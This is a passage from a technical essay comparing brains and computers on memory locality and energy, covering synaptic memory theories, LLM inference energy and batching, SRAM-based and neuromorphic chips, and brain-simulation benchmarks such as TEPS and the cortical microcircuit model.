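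In *The Coding Question*, Gallistel (2017) describes a bee that has been feeding at one site and has learned about another from a fellow bee's dance. If the first site runs out of nectar, the bee can fly straight to the second. Suppose the first site is 200 metres east and 100 metres north of the hive, and the second is 50 metres east and 300 metres north. The bee has to subtract the first position from the second to work out that it should fly 150 metres west and 200 metres north. It learned the two positions at different times and may never have combined them before. Gallistel concludes that the brain must be able to retrieve stored numbers and use them in new calculations.

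Gallistel doubts that a brain could retrieve a number from a synapse even if the synapse can hold 4.7 bits. The receiving cell gets only the product of the synapse's strength *w* and the rate *r* of arriving spikes. If w × r = 28, the strength might be 7 and the rate 4, or the strength 14 and the rate 2.

This objection is weaker than it looks. A network that needs w × r doesn't need w separately, and synapses are efficient precisely because they produce the product without first retrieving w. A circuit could also recover w by using a fixed test signal. If r is always 4, a result of 28 means that w is 7. Reading a single unreliable synapse this way might take hundreds of spikes, but reading a group of synapses that store the same value could be faster.

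Networks of synapses can also work as addressable memories. Nagle, Stevensen and Ball (2021), in *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition*, set Gallistel and King's claim against a correlation matrix memory, a type of network from 1972, using the example of scrub jays. These birds hide food in thousands of places and avoid hidden food that they later learn will have spoiled. The network stores each pair of key k and value v by applying Hebb's rule to the synapses between them. If every key has length one, presenting the key k₁ gives

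v₁ + (k₁ · k₂)v₂ + (k₁ · k₃)v₃ + …,

where k₁ · k₂ measures how much two keys overlap. If the keys don't overlap at all, the network returns v₁ exactly. If k₁ and k₂ overlap by 0.2, a fifth of the second memory leaks into the answer. So a network of synapses can look up a stored item by its key, though only reliably when the keys are distinct. The bee would still need another circuit to do the subtraction.

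Gallistel's best evidence comes from the cerebellum. Experimenters stimulated the input fibres of a single Purkinje cell, a large neuron, in a ferret, then stimulated a second input after a fixed delay. After 30 to 200 or more repetitions, the first signal alone made the cell stop firing for about the length of the delay, however long the signal lasted. Drugs that block inhibition from other neurons didn't remove the pause, but blocking one type of receptor on the cell did. The cell therefore seems to have stored the length of the delay inside itself.

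Some findings also count against the idea that synaptic strength stores lasting memories. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, a 2026 review, describes experiments by Ryan and colleagues in which rodents recovered a fear memory after the experimenters had chemically reversed the synaptic strengthening that came with learning. Synapses also seem too unstable to hold a memory for decades. According to *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, most synaptic proteins have half-lives of two to five days. With a half-life of five days, only about a thousandth of the original molecules would remain after 50 days.

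Most researchers who study engrams, the physical traces of memories, still think that synapses are the main store. *What is memory?*, a collection of articles by several groups, reports a clear consensus that engrams lie in specific assemblies of synapses. In one of those articles, Pignatelli, Ryan and Tonegawa propose that the pattern of connections among engram cells holds the memory. On that view, the memory could survive a loss of synaptic strength as long as the right cells remained connected. A cell can also replace a synapse's proteins one at a time without the synapse losing its structure. Small spines can vanish within days, but Karbowski and Urban note that large ones can last for months or years. They treat memory as a property of the whole population of spines.

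The molecular theory has a bigger gap. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* says the theory's mechanism still lacks substantial validation. Gallistel is right that nobody has shown how synapses store an exact number for later arithmetic, but nobody has shown how RNA does it either.

Even if Gallistel is right, the Purkinje cell is poor evidence against locality, because the same cell stores the delay and uses it to time its response. Memory and processing are then at least as close together as they are in a synapse. The theory would weaken the case for locality only if other circuits regularly had to retrieve numbers stored inside a cell.

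### What storing memories in place costs

Information that a brain stores in its working circuits is difficult to use anywhere else. Yang describes three ways this limits the brain. Two areas may respond to the same object with such different patterns of activity that each has to learn to decode the other's. The patterns also drift over days or weeks even when behaviour stays the same, so a circuit that reads them has to keep adjusting. Finally, a pattern from one person's brain would mean nothing in another's, whereas weights can be copied between identical digital networks.

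None of this matters much for catching a ball, because the circuits that receive the information have learned alongside the circuits that send it, and the task is over long before the patterns drift. It matters more when someone wants to use an old fact for a new purpose or explain it to another person. Yang argues that the brain solves this problem by translating its patterns into symbols, which different areas and different people can each connect to their own patterns. Some neurons in the temporal lobe seem to work this way, including one that responded to pictures of the actor Jennifer Aniston and to her written and spoken name. But a symbol leaves out most of the detail, which is why telling someone how to ride a bicycle doesn't teach them to ride one.

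Local storage doesn't guarantee local learning either. Hebb's rule uses only what is available at the synapse, but it can't tell whether a change will improve the animal's behaviour. One solution is a chemical such as dopamine or acetylcholine that spreads widely and tells many synapses at once when to learn. A model that Gershman and colleagues describe uses the rule

Δw ∝ m × g × (x − w),

where m is a signal sent to the whole network, g is a signal local to the receiving neuron and x is the input. Both m and g are either zero or one. The synapse moves its strength towards the input, but only when both signals are on, and m comes from elsewhere.

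Artificial networks usually learn by backpropagation, which needs much more specific information. A neuron in an early layer affects the result only through the neurons after it. To work out its share *e* of the final error, it needs the errors of those later neurons, each multiplied by the strength of the connection to it:

e = s × (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ),

where s measures how strongly the neuron's output responds to its input. A computer can read the same weights in either direction, but a synapse mostly sends signals one way. A brain that learned like this would need return connections with suitable strengths of their own. Researchers have proposed several approximations that might work in real neurons, but nobody knows whether the brain uses any of them.

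Such signals would add to the brain's communication, but far less than moving the weights would. In the earlier example of a layer with 100 million weights, backpropagation would send only one error per neuron. The return connections might need another 100 million synapses, but the brain wouldn't have to move their strengths either.

The brain therefore has separate memories and often moves information between them, but it doesn't seem to fetch the strength of a synapse from somewhere else each time a spike arrives. Long-term connection strengths stay where the brain uses them, and the signals that pass between regions carry activity, cues and perhaps errors.

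## How far chips have closed the gap between memory and arithmetic

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimates that a computer uses about 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers but 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from main memory. According to his column in Communications of the ACM, reading the memory cells uses almost none of the energy for a fetch, and nearly all the rest goes into moving data. Sending the two numbers one millimetre across a chip takes 1.9 picojoules, about 95 times as much as adding them. That is 30 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, between Byrnes's figure of 11 and Cannell's of 100.

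Dally gives an example of how much energy locality can save. A machine has 16 chips with 256 processors each, and every processor sits in the middle of its own two megabytes of memory. To add up a large table, each processor can sum the numbers in its own memory and pass on a single total. If the program instead scatters the work and data at random, the same sum takes about 350 times as much energy.

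The 64,000-fold gap between adding and fetching is an extreme case. On a general-purpose processor, handling the instruction raises the energy of an addition from 20 femtojoules to 80 picojoules, so a memory access takes only 15 times as much. Accelerators avoid most of that overhead, but they also keep their main memory closer, so each fetch takes less energy. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* lists a stack of HBM4, the high-bandwidth memory of 2026, that delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second on 40 watts, or three picojoules per bit. That is about a seventh of Dally's figure for ordinary memory. Fetching a 16-bit weight then takes 49 picojoules, about 300 times the 0.16 picojoules Dally gives for multiplying it by an input and adding the product to a total.

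### Generating text for one user

Whether slow memory matters depends on a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves from memory:

arithmetic intensity = operations ÷ bytes moved.

Language models have a very low arithmetic intensity when they generate text. They produce one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a conventional model uses every weight for every token. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of eight bits each, or 70 gigabytes, and runs on an H100 that reads 3.3 terabytes per second. For a single user, the chip can produce at most

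3,300 GB per second ÷ 70 GB per token ≈ 47 tokens per second,

however fast its arithmetic is. Each byte supports one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is two. An H100 can perform about 600 eight-bit operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so it uses about a third of one percent of its arithmetic capacity.

Reading the user's prompt is much more efficient because all of its tokens are available at the start, so the chip can apply each weight to all of them at once. A 1,000-token prompt has an intensity of about 2,000, so the speed of reading it depends on arithmetic instead of memory.

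Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured single-user generation on a server with eight H100s. Running a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights drew 3.2 kilowatts and used 33 joules per token. That works out to 97 tokens per second, about half what the memory bandwidth allows.

At three picojoules per bit, reading all of that model's weights takes about 3.4 joules, a tenth of the total. When today's hardware serves one user, most of the rest probably goes into keeping eight powerful chips running while they wait for data. Cannell's calculation of the energy needed to move weights leaves this out.

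Storing weights farther from the arithmetic makes a model much slower and increases the energy it uses. Yang and Armour also ran two large models on a chip whose fast memory was too small to hold them, so 57% of one model's weights and 91% of the other's stayed in the host processor's slower memory. Compared with the trend for models that fit, these ran at 4 to 22% of the speed and used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token.

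### What batching saves and what it adds

With a batch of B users, each fetched weight serves B tokens, so the intensity rises from 2 to 2B. The H100 in the example would need a batch of about 300 to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula, which can be written as

E(B) = m + k/B,

where k is the energy for loading the weights once and m is the energy that each token needs for itself. Larger batches shrink the second term but can't reduce the first.

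In Yang and Armour's tests, serving one request at a time used on average 6.6 times as much energy per token as serving many at once (range 2.9 to 18.5 across seven setups). With single requests, the server produced about an eleventh as many tokens but still drew two thirds as much power. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) points out that longer answers also spread fixed energy over more tokens, though they increase the total energy per request.

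Modern software shortens the wait for a batch to fill by letting new requests join as old ones finish. But a large batch can make each step take longer. The H100 takes 21 milliseconds to read the 70-gigabyte model. With 300 users, the arithmetic takes about as long, but the chip can do both at once, so each user still gets up to 47 tokens per second. With 600 users, the arithmetic takes 42 milliseconds, which limits each user to 24 tokens per second.

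Memory usually runs out before that. Each user in a batch needs a separate record of the conversation so far, called the key-value cache, which the model rereads for every token. An 80-gigabyte chip that holds a 70-gigabyte model has 10 gigabytes left, or 33 megabytes for each of 300 users. For a model shaped like Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that is enough for about 200 tokens each. Operators spread models over several chips partly to make room for larger batches.

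Models that split their weights into experts, such as DeepSeek's, fetch fewer weights per token. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that Mixtral-8×7B, which uses two experts per token, took about as much energy per token as an ordinary model with eight billion weights. Sharing fetched weights among users works less well with experts, because different users need different ones. Yang and Armour estimate that with 14 to 131 requests running, each step used between 27% and 97% of the experts. Making each weight smaller helps any model, and going from 16 bits to eight cut energy by about a quarter, with no measurable change in overall test scores.

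### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp argues that language models already use less energy per word than people do. People speak about 200 words per minute and the brain uses about 20 watts, so each word takes

20 J per second ÷ 3.33 words per second = 6 J.

Olin-Ammentorp used measurements of 12 language models on H100 and newer Nvidia chips and assumed two tokens per word. The models used significantly less energy per word than the estimate for humans.

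The human figure counts all of the brain's power as energy used for speech. Olin-Ammentorp defends this because a speaker can't switch off vision, hearing or the regulation of the body. That is reasonable for estimating the energy needed to run a brain, but the brain uses nearly as much energy when a person is silent. If speech accounted for a tenth of the brain's power, each word would take 0.6 joules. On the other hand, a brain can't work without a body, and counting the whole body's 100 watts would give 30 joules per word.

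The machine figures are also incomplete. They come from *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), which rejects a batch size of one as unrealistic for a commercial service. The benchmark's newer measurements, in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), use the largest batches each setup can sustain and count only the energy used by the GPUs, which take 50 to 70% of a data centre's power. Yang and Armour cite Google's finding that serving a model takes about 1.7 times the energy of the active accelerators alone.

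Yang and Armour's results make it possible to try other assumptions. This table keeps Olin-Ammentorp's two tokens per word:

| Case | Joules per word |
|---|---|
| Person, a tenth of the brain's power | 0.6 |
| Person, whole brain | 6 |
| Person, whole body | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B model, large batches, GPUs only | About 6 |
| The same, with data-centre overhead | About 10 |
| Model using 12 billion weights per token, one user, GPUs only | About 20 |
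| Model using 70 billion weights per token, one user, GPUs only | About 66 |

Two tokens per word is high for English, which typically uses about 1.3, so the machine figures could be a third lower. Even so, the machine's advantage is much less secure than Olin-Ammentorp's result suggests, because it depends on small models, large batches or a narrow definition of what to count.

Words are also a poor unit of work because the thinking that precedes them uses energy too. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Yang and Armour found that turning this on raised energy use by about 3.7 times. A person who thinks for a minute and then says ten words has used about 126 joules per word.

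Whole tasks make a fairer comparison. Yang and Armour measured the energy that AI models used per correct answer on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Among 29 setups that got at least 80% right, the energy ranged from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours. Human contestants have three hours for 15 problems, during which a brain uses 60 watt-hours, so a strong student who solves ten uses six watt-hours per correct answer. The most efficient setups use less than that and the least efficient use about eight times as much, so neither side has a clear lead, although only the models had the benefit of batching.

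### Energy per operation

Olin-Ammentorp also compares single operations. If the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and neurons fire 0.7 times a second on average, 20 watts pays for

0.7 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ ÷ 20 = 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule.

Most of the 170 accelerators in the survey that Olin-Ammentorp used fall below this range, but some that work with four-bit or eight-bit numbers reach it. If the trend continues, chips could match the brain within a decade.

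But this compares the peak efficiency of chips with the average efficiency of a working brain. An H100's rated peak is nearly three trillion eight-bit operations per joule, or about 1.4 trillion weight uses, since each use takes a multiplication and an addition. In Yang and Armour's single-user test, the H100s used 70 billion weights for 33 joules, or about two billion per joule. By that measure, the brain is 1,650 to 16,500 times more efficient. The average saving from batching would reduce that to 250 to 2,500 times.

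A 16-bit multiplication is more precise than a synaptic event, so these ratios somewhat favor the brain. They still show that memory, far more than arithmetic, keeps GPUs from reaching their advertised efficiency.

Arithmetic could also become much more energy-efficient. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that conventional chips could eventually reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, allowing for energy lost in wires and leaking transistors. That is 134 times the top of the brain's range. If one such operation is equivalent to a synaptic event, Cannell was wrong that the brain is close to the best efficiency conventional hardware can reach.

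### Why fast memory is small

The obvious remedy is to keep all the weights in SRAM on the processor chip, but SRAM takes up a lot of space because it needs six transistors per bit. DRAM is much denser, but good capacitors and fast logic are difficult to make on the same chip, so manufacturers usually put them on separate chips. SRAM has also nearly stopped shrinking. Its density didn't improve between the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre chip generations, according to 虎嗅网's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site.

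According to Dally, 256 megabytes of SRAM takes up about 100 square millimetres. At that density, a 70-gigabyte model would need 27,000 square millimetres, the area of 34 H100s, with no room left for arithmetic. Cannell estimates the brain's capacity at 125 terabytes, which would need about 49 square metres of silicon, whereas the cortex has an area of about a quarter of a square metre.

A large SRAM is slower and uses more energy per read than a small one. Reading 64 bits from an eight-kilobyte block takes 0.64 picojoules and 0.3 nanoseconds. Reading them from a 256-megabyte memory made of the same blocks takes 58 picojoules and 12.3 nanoseconds, because the data has to travel up to 15 millimetres each way. The large memory uses about a third as much energy per bit as HBM4, while the small block uses less than 1% as much. To get the full benefit of SRAM, a chip needs many processors that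 each work mainly on their own small piece of it.

### Chips that hold every weight in SRAM

Cerebras, an American company, has built the largest such chip by using nearly all of a silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. Each chip has 900,000 processors and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, or about 49 kilobytes per processor. The CS-4, a system announced in August 2026, contains three of these chips. 凤凰网's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the system's total memory bandwidth as 129.6 petabytes per second and its power as 125 to 135 kilowatts.

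Each Cerebras wafer can read all of its memory in about a microsecond, while an H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read all of its own. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the CS-4 generates more than 4,400 tokens per second for each user. Cerebras says this is up to 30 times the speed of GPU systems.

At that speed, a token takes about 227 microseconds. The model has 36 layers that must run one after another, and the processors holding a layer need at most about a microsecond to read its weights. Reading weights therefore takes no more than a sixth of that time. The rest is spent on arithmetic, passing signals between processors and waiting for earlier steps, so memory bandwidth is no longer the main limit.

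Memory capacity is now the main limit. One stack of HBM4, about the size of a fingernail, can hold more data than a whole Cerebras wafer. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) uses Kimi K3, an open model with about three trillion weights, as an example. At four bits each, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes, or 16 gigabytes for each of the model's 93 layers. 24 layers need a wafer each because they also store key-value caches, and the other 69 fit two to a wafer, so the model needs 59 wafers.

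The weights stay in place, and only activations pass between wafers, much as in the cortex. Each hop takes about two microseconds, and the hops together add about 120 microseconds per token. At 2,000 tokens per second, that is nearly a quarter of the time available for each token.

The links between wafers are also narrow. Each wafer in the CS-4 can exchange about 300 gigabytes per second with the outside, less than a hundred-thousandth of its internal bandwidth. Reloading a wafer's weights through that link would take about 150 milliseconds, so the design works well only if weights rarely move.

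Sending fewer activations would help such machines. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* tested artificial neurons with several branches, each of which processes its own inputs before the neuron combines the results. An image-recognition network built this way kept its accuracy with a quarter as many neuron outputs and the same number of weights.

Groq, another American company, uses many small chips instead of one huge one. Its compiler plans every movement of data in advance, so the chip needs no caches. The first Groq chip holds 230 megabytes of SRAM and reads it at up to 80 terabytes per second, about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100. In early 2024, Groq's service generated about 240 tokens per second for each user of a 70-billion-weight Llama model. But storing a model of that size with eight-bit weights takes about 305 of these chips. *Challenges and Research Directions*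 concludes that language models soon became too large for this approach, and that both Groq and Cerebras had to add DRAM. Keeping all the weights in SRAM is still possible, but doing so for Kimi K3 takes 59 wafers.

Large companies think the speed is worth paying for. Nvidia paid $20 billion in its deal for Groq's technology (Amir, *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode*, 2026). Cerebras now processes prompts on AMD's GPUs and generates the answers on its own wafers, so each type of chip does the work that suits its arithmetic intensity. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that this arrangement produces five times more tokens per megawatt at the same speed.

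IBM modeled its NorthPole chip more deliberately on the cortex. It has 256 processors with memory beside each one, 224 megabytes in total, and doesn't use external memory for weights while it runs. Its internal bandwidth is about 13 terabytes per second. In 2024, IBM ran a language model with three billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards. They produced 28,356 tokens per second on 672 watts, with less than a millisecond per token for each user. That is 24 millijoules per token, or eight picojoules per weight, against about 470 picojoules per weight for the H100s serving one user. The NorthPole figure is for a small batch of about 28 users rather than a single user. The main drawback is again capacity, since a 70-gigabyte model would need more than 300 chips.

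### Arithmetic next to DRAM

Most companies have instead tried to make DRAM faster. A stack of high-bandwidth memory delivered 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 and delivers 2,048 in 2026. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator uses eight stacks, for a total of about 16 terabytes per second. At that rate, it could generate up to 234 tokens per second for one user of the 70-gigabyte model.

But capacity has grown almost as quickly as bandwidth. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, and reading all of it takes about 18 milliseconds, not much less than the H100's 24. Arithmetic has also improved faster than memory. From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

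*Challenges and Research Directions* compares two ways of bringing DRAM and arithmetic closer together. One, processing-in-memory, puts small processors on the memory chip itself, as Samsung and SK Hynix have done, and gives five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt. But each processor reaches only its own bank of 32 to 64 megabytes, so programmers have to cut a 70-gigabyte model into more than a thousand pieces that rarely need to communicate. Logic made with DRAM technology is also slower and uses more power.

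Processing-near-memory keeps memory and arithmetic on separate chips, stacked or side by side. The gain is smaller than with processing-in-memory, two to five times, but each piece of a divided model can be as large as 16 to 32 gigabytes. The paper favours this design for data centres, because most language models would be hard to divide finely enough for processing-in-memory. Phones may suit processing-in-memory better, since they run smaller models for one user. The cortex is an extreme case of processing-in-memory, which works there because the cortex's networks developed around the division.

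### Analogue and spiking chips

Analogue in-memory computing removes the fetch altogether. Each weight is stored as the conductance G of a memory cell, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The inputs arrive as voltages V, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up on one wire:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ.

The column therefore does the work of an artificial neuron in a single step, much as a dendrite does. In 2023, IBM demonstrated a speech-recognition chip with 35 million such cells that performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. Each use of a weight takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip achieved up to about six trillion weight uses per joule, which is within the estimated range for the brain.

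The chip is tiny by the standards of language models, since a model with 70 billion weights would need 2,000 such chips even with one cell per weight. The stored values are also noisy and drift over time, and the converters between analogue and digital signals take up space and use energy. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) see arrays like these as a possible way past the von Neumann bottleneck, but list variation between devices among the unsolved engineering problems. This variation also makes it harder to copy weights from one chip to another, and Hinton considered such copying the great strength of digital machines.

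Neuromorphic chips save energy mainly by working only when a spike arrives. Each of the 128 cores in Intel's Loihi 2 stores the strengths of its own synapses and exchanges spikes with the others as short messages. The chip holds up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, note that Loihi 2 has to finish all its processing at each time step, whereas SpiNNcloud's chips run without a common step.

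Intel's largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, has 1,152 chips, 128 billion synapses and a total memory bandwidth of 16 petabytes per second. Intel reports more than 15 trillion operations per joule, but this figure is for a test network with only a tenth of the possible connections and a tenth of its neurons active. In early tests in 2025, a language model with 370 million weights ran on Loihi 2 up to three times as fast as comparable models on a small GPU, using half the energy. This gain is useful but far smaller than the thousandfold advantages people often expect from brain-like chips.

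Chiel and colleagues cite an estimate that energy use grows with the square of the number of neurons in dense accelerators but only linearly in brains. This difference comes mostly from how the networks are connected. On any hardware, doubling the number of neurons quadruples the connections if every neuron connects to every other, but only doubles them if each neuron keeps a fixed number of connections. Neuromorphic chips benefit from sparse networks because they can skip missing connections and silent neurons, while GPUs work best on dense blocks of numbers.

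Sending spikes between neuromorphic chips over a circuit board is much slower and takes far more energy than sending them within a chip. *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore mounts 64 chips on one 300-millimetre silicon wafer that carries the wires between them. The system has 150 million neurons and 6.4 billion synapses, and uses about 100 watts. Zhu and colleagues report 4.9 picojoules per synaptic event, though their peak speed of 64 trillion events per second at 100 watts would imply about 1.6. The brain uses 17 to 170 times less energy per event than the higher figure.

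At its peak, DarwinWafer could use each synapse 10,000 times a second, while the brain uses each about once. The chip is fast enough but has too little memory. Matching the brain's synapse count, 10¹⁴ by the lower estimate, would take more than 15,000 wafers and 1.6 megawatts. Groups have used neuromorphic chips to run models of real brains, but for ordinary AI the shortage of memory matters more.

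| System | Memory for weights | Rate of access | Best measured result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 26 TB/s | 97 tokens per second for one user of a 70-billion-weight model | Idle arithmetic |
| Cerebras CS-4 | 132 GB | 129.6 PB/s | 4,400 tokens per second per user on GPT-OSS-120B | Capacity per wafer |
| First Groq chip | 230 MB | 80 TB/s | About 240 tokens per second per user on a 70-billion-weight model, many chips | Chips per model |
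| NorthPole | 224 MB | 13 TB/s | 24 mJ per token on a 3-billion-weight model, 16 cards | Chips per model |
| IBM analogue chip | 35 million cells | Whole columns at once | 12.4 trillion operations per joule | Noise and capacity |
| Hala Point (Loihi 2) | 128 billion synapses | 16 PB/s | 15 trillion operations per joule | Needs sparse networks |
| DarwinWafer | 6.4 billion synapses | 64 trillion synapses per second | 4.9 pJ per synaptic event | Capacity |

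### Why a single stream still favours the brain

A brain serves one person and doesn't need to share its weights with other users. Robots also have to work without sharing, because they must respond to their own surroundings too quickly to wait for a batch. Olin-Ammentorp thinks language models now use less energy per word than people do, but still gives the brain a clear lead for work that can't be batched.

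The brain leads in energy and storage capacity but is far behind in speed. At two tokens per word, people speak about seven tokens per second, so the CS-4 is over 600 times faster even for one user.

Energy is the problem for such machines. A lone user of Kimi K3 would keep only one of the 59 wafers busy at a time. If the wafers all drew full power for that user at 2,000 tokens per second, each token would take about 1,300 joules. Idle wafers would use less, but unlike idle synapses, they would still waste a good deal of energy because SRAM leaks current whenever it is on. Cerebras keeps the wafers busy by processing many users' requests at once.

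This matters more as the memory grows. Matching one brain's memory capacity, as Cannell estimates it, would take about 2,800 Cerebras wafers or 430 Rubin accelerators. The wafers would draw over 120 megawatts at full power.

A slower type of memory called high-bandwidth flash might come closer. *Challenges and Research Directions* describes this proposed memory, which stacks the kind of chips used in solid-state drives. Each stack would hold 512 gigabytes, read 1.6 terabytes per second and use less than 80 watts. About 244 stacks could hold a brain's worth of weights on less than 20 kilowatts, about a thousand times the brain's power. Together they could read 400 terabytes per second, more than enough for neurons that fire about once a second. But flash delivers data in blocks of thousands of bytes after a delay of microseconds, and repeated writing wears it out. It therefore suits fixed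 weights better than weights that change with use, as synapses can.

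## What happens when brain networks run on conventional machines

We can compare the two architectures more directly by running a brain's network on a conventional machine. The machine must update every neuron's voltage thousands of times per simulated second and deliver each spike to thousands of synapses, many of them on neurons that other processors handle. Each synapse needs little arithmetic, so memory and communication mostly determine the speed.

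### How many links a machine can follow each second

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, a 2015 estimate, compares brains and computers by communication alone. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, where an edge is a link between two points in a network. The unit comes from Graph500, a ranking of supercomputers. In the Graph500 test, a machine builds a huge random network, picks a starting point and finds its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every connected point. Its score is the number of links divided by the time taken.

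A brain can't take this test, but one can count how often signals cross its synapses:

TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second.

AI Impacts estimated the brain's performance at 18 to 640 trillion TEPS, assuming 180 to 320 trillion synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Most of that 36-fold range comes from uncertainty about the firing rate. Much of this comparison has used 100 trillion synapses and one spike per second, which gives 100 trillion TEPS.

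The fastest machine of 2014, Sequoia in California, traversed about 23 trillion graph edges per second, just above the bottom of the estimated range for the brain. By June 2025, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku held the record at 204 trillion, using 152,064 nodes (separate computers in a cluster), according to Graph500. In November 2025, NVIDIA announced that 8,192 H100 GPUs had reached 410 trillion, about two thirds of the upper estimate for the brain and four times the middle one. A faster machine may have appeared since.

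These scores don't mean that the H100s could run a brain in real time. NVIDIA's test network had 2.2 trillion points, far more than the brain has neurons, but only 35 trillion links, about a third as many as the brain has synapses. Each point had about 32 links on average, while AI Impacts gives 3,600 to 6,400 for a neuron, counting inputs and outputs. AI Impacts argues that the total number of links matters much more than how they are divided among points, and that is reasonable for a search like this.

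The pattern of links probably makes the test harder than simulating a brain. The test's networks are generated to imitate properties common in real ones, according to SPEC's *854.graph500_s*, which describes a version of the benchmark. But the links are random, so there is no good way to divide the network into neighbourhoods and give each to one processor. The cortex has many more short connections than long ones, so a simulator can keep much of the traffic inside a processor.

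The test is also easier than a brain simulation in two other ways. Many Graph500 programs skip links that lead to points they have already reached, although the score still counts them. A brain simulator can't skip a synapse when a spike arrives, because the receiving neuron needs the input. The search also takes only a few rounds. At 410 trillion TEPS, NVIDIA's machine gets through 35 trillion links in about 85 milliseconds, so each round can last many milliseconds and carry huge batches of messages. A brain simulation usually needs 1,000 to 10,000 rounds for every second of brain activity. TEPS therefore mainly measures bandwidth, and a machine with an excellent score could still be slow at exchanging many small messages in quick succession.

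Older programs for searching a large network moved pieces of it to whichever processor needed them. NVIDIA's record-breaking program leaves the network in place and sends small messages to the processors that hold the relevant part, grouping the messages to use the links between processors efficiently. The fastest search method on conventional hardware therefore resembles the cortex, which also keeps stored connections in place and moves only signals.

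Machines compare much less favourably on energy. If each H100 draws its rated 700 watts, the GPUs alone use 5.7 megawatts and traverse about 70 million links per joule. A brain that runs at 100 trillion TEPS on 20 watts traverses five trillion per joule, 70,000 times as many.

The price of communication has also fallen much more slowly than AI Impacts expected. In 2015 it estimated that a billion TEPS cost $0.26 an hour, and guessed that this price would fall tenfold every four years, bringing brain-level TEPS under $100 an hour sometime between 2022 and 2029. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the record run cost about $0.05 an hour per billion TEPS, only a fivefold improvement in a decade. At that price, even 18 trillion TEPS, the lower estimate for the brain, would cost about $900 an hour.

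### A square millimetre of cortex

The best-measured test of a real brain network uses a much smaller model, which represents the about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses beneath one square millimetre of cortex. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) compares the speed and energy use of a range of machines that have run this model since its publication in 2014.

They measure speed with the real-time factor:

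real-time factor = computing time ÷ simulated time.

A real-time factor of ten means a second of brain activity takes ten seconds to compute, and a factor below one means the simulation runs faster than real time. Researchers measure energy at the wall socket and divide it by the number of synaptic events. The model produces about 960 million synaptic events per simulated second.

| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event |
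|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 Intel processors | 2.5 | 9.9 microjoules |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4.4 microjoules |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 0.60 microjoules |
| 2022 | 2 AMD processors | 0.67 | 0.33 microjoules |
| 2023 | 1 gaming GPU (RTX 4090) | 0.27 | 0.074 microjoules |
| 2023 | 35 reprogrammable chips (neuroAIx) | 0.05 | 0.048 microjoules |

SpiNNaker is a neuromorphic machine made of many small processors and a network designed to send spikes. Its chips were made with a 130-nanometre process, while the Intel processors of 2018 used a 22-nanometre one. After its programmers improved the software, SpiNNaker still used less than a tenth as much energy per event as the Intel processors, which is good evidence that an architecture built around spikes helps. A few years later, ordinary processors and GPUs had overtaken it, mostly through newer manufacturing and better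 programs. Senk and colleagues expect that specialised designs would lead again if built with the latest technology.

A conventional machine with a single graphics card can simulate a realistic piece of cortical wiring nearly four times as fast as real time. Senk and colleagues observe that as the number of processors approaches the number of neurons, the von Neumann bottleneck seems to ease even in conventional machines. Each core of a modern processor then handles only several hundred neurons and needs only a small share of the data.

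Senk and colleagues cite estimates that the brain uses 19 to 760 femtojoules per synaptic event, so even the best machine in the table still uses between 63,000 and 2.5 million times as much energy. One reason is that most of these programs update every neuron every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not it has received a spike. For this model, that makes 770 million updates per simulated second, nearly as many as the synaptic events.

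The model also provides a check on TEPS. The gaming GPU processed about 3.5 billion synaptic events per second, while each H100 in NVIDIA's Graph500 run traversed 50 billion edges per second, 14 times as many. Part of the gap may arise because an H100 has faster memory and a small model may not keep a GPU fully busy, but the gap is still large for a simulation that sent nothing over a network. Traversing an edge therefore seems to take considerably less work than processing a synaptic event, and AI Impacts is right to describe its estimate as a lower bound on what a simulation needs.

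### The speed limit set by latency

Once a simulation runs on several machines, they have to exchange spikes before they can go on. Suppose they must do so every Δ seconds of simulated time, and a message takes at least L seconds to arrive. The simulation can't run faster than

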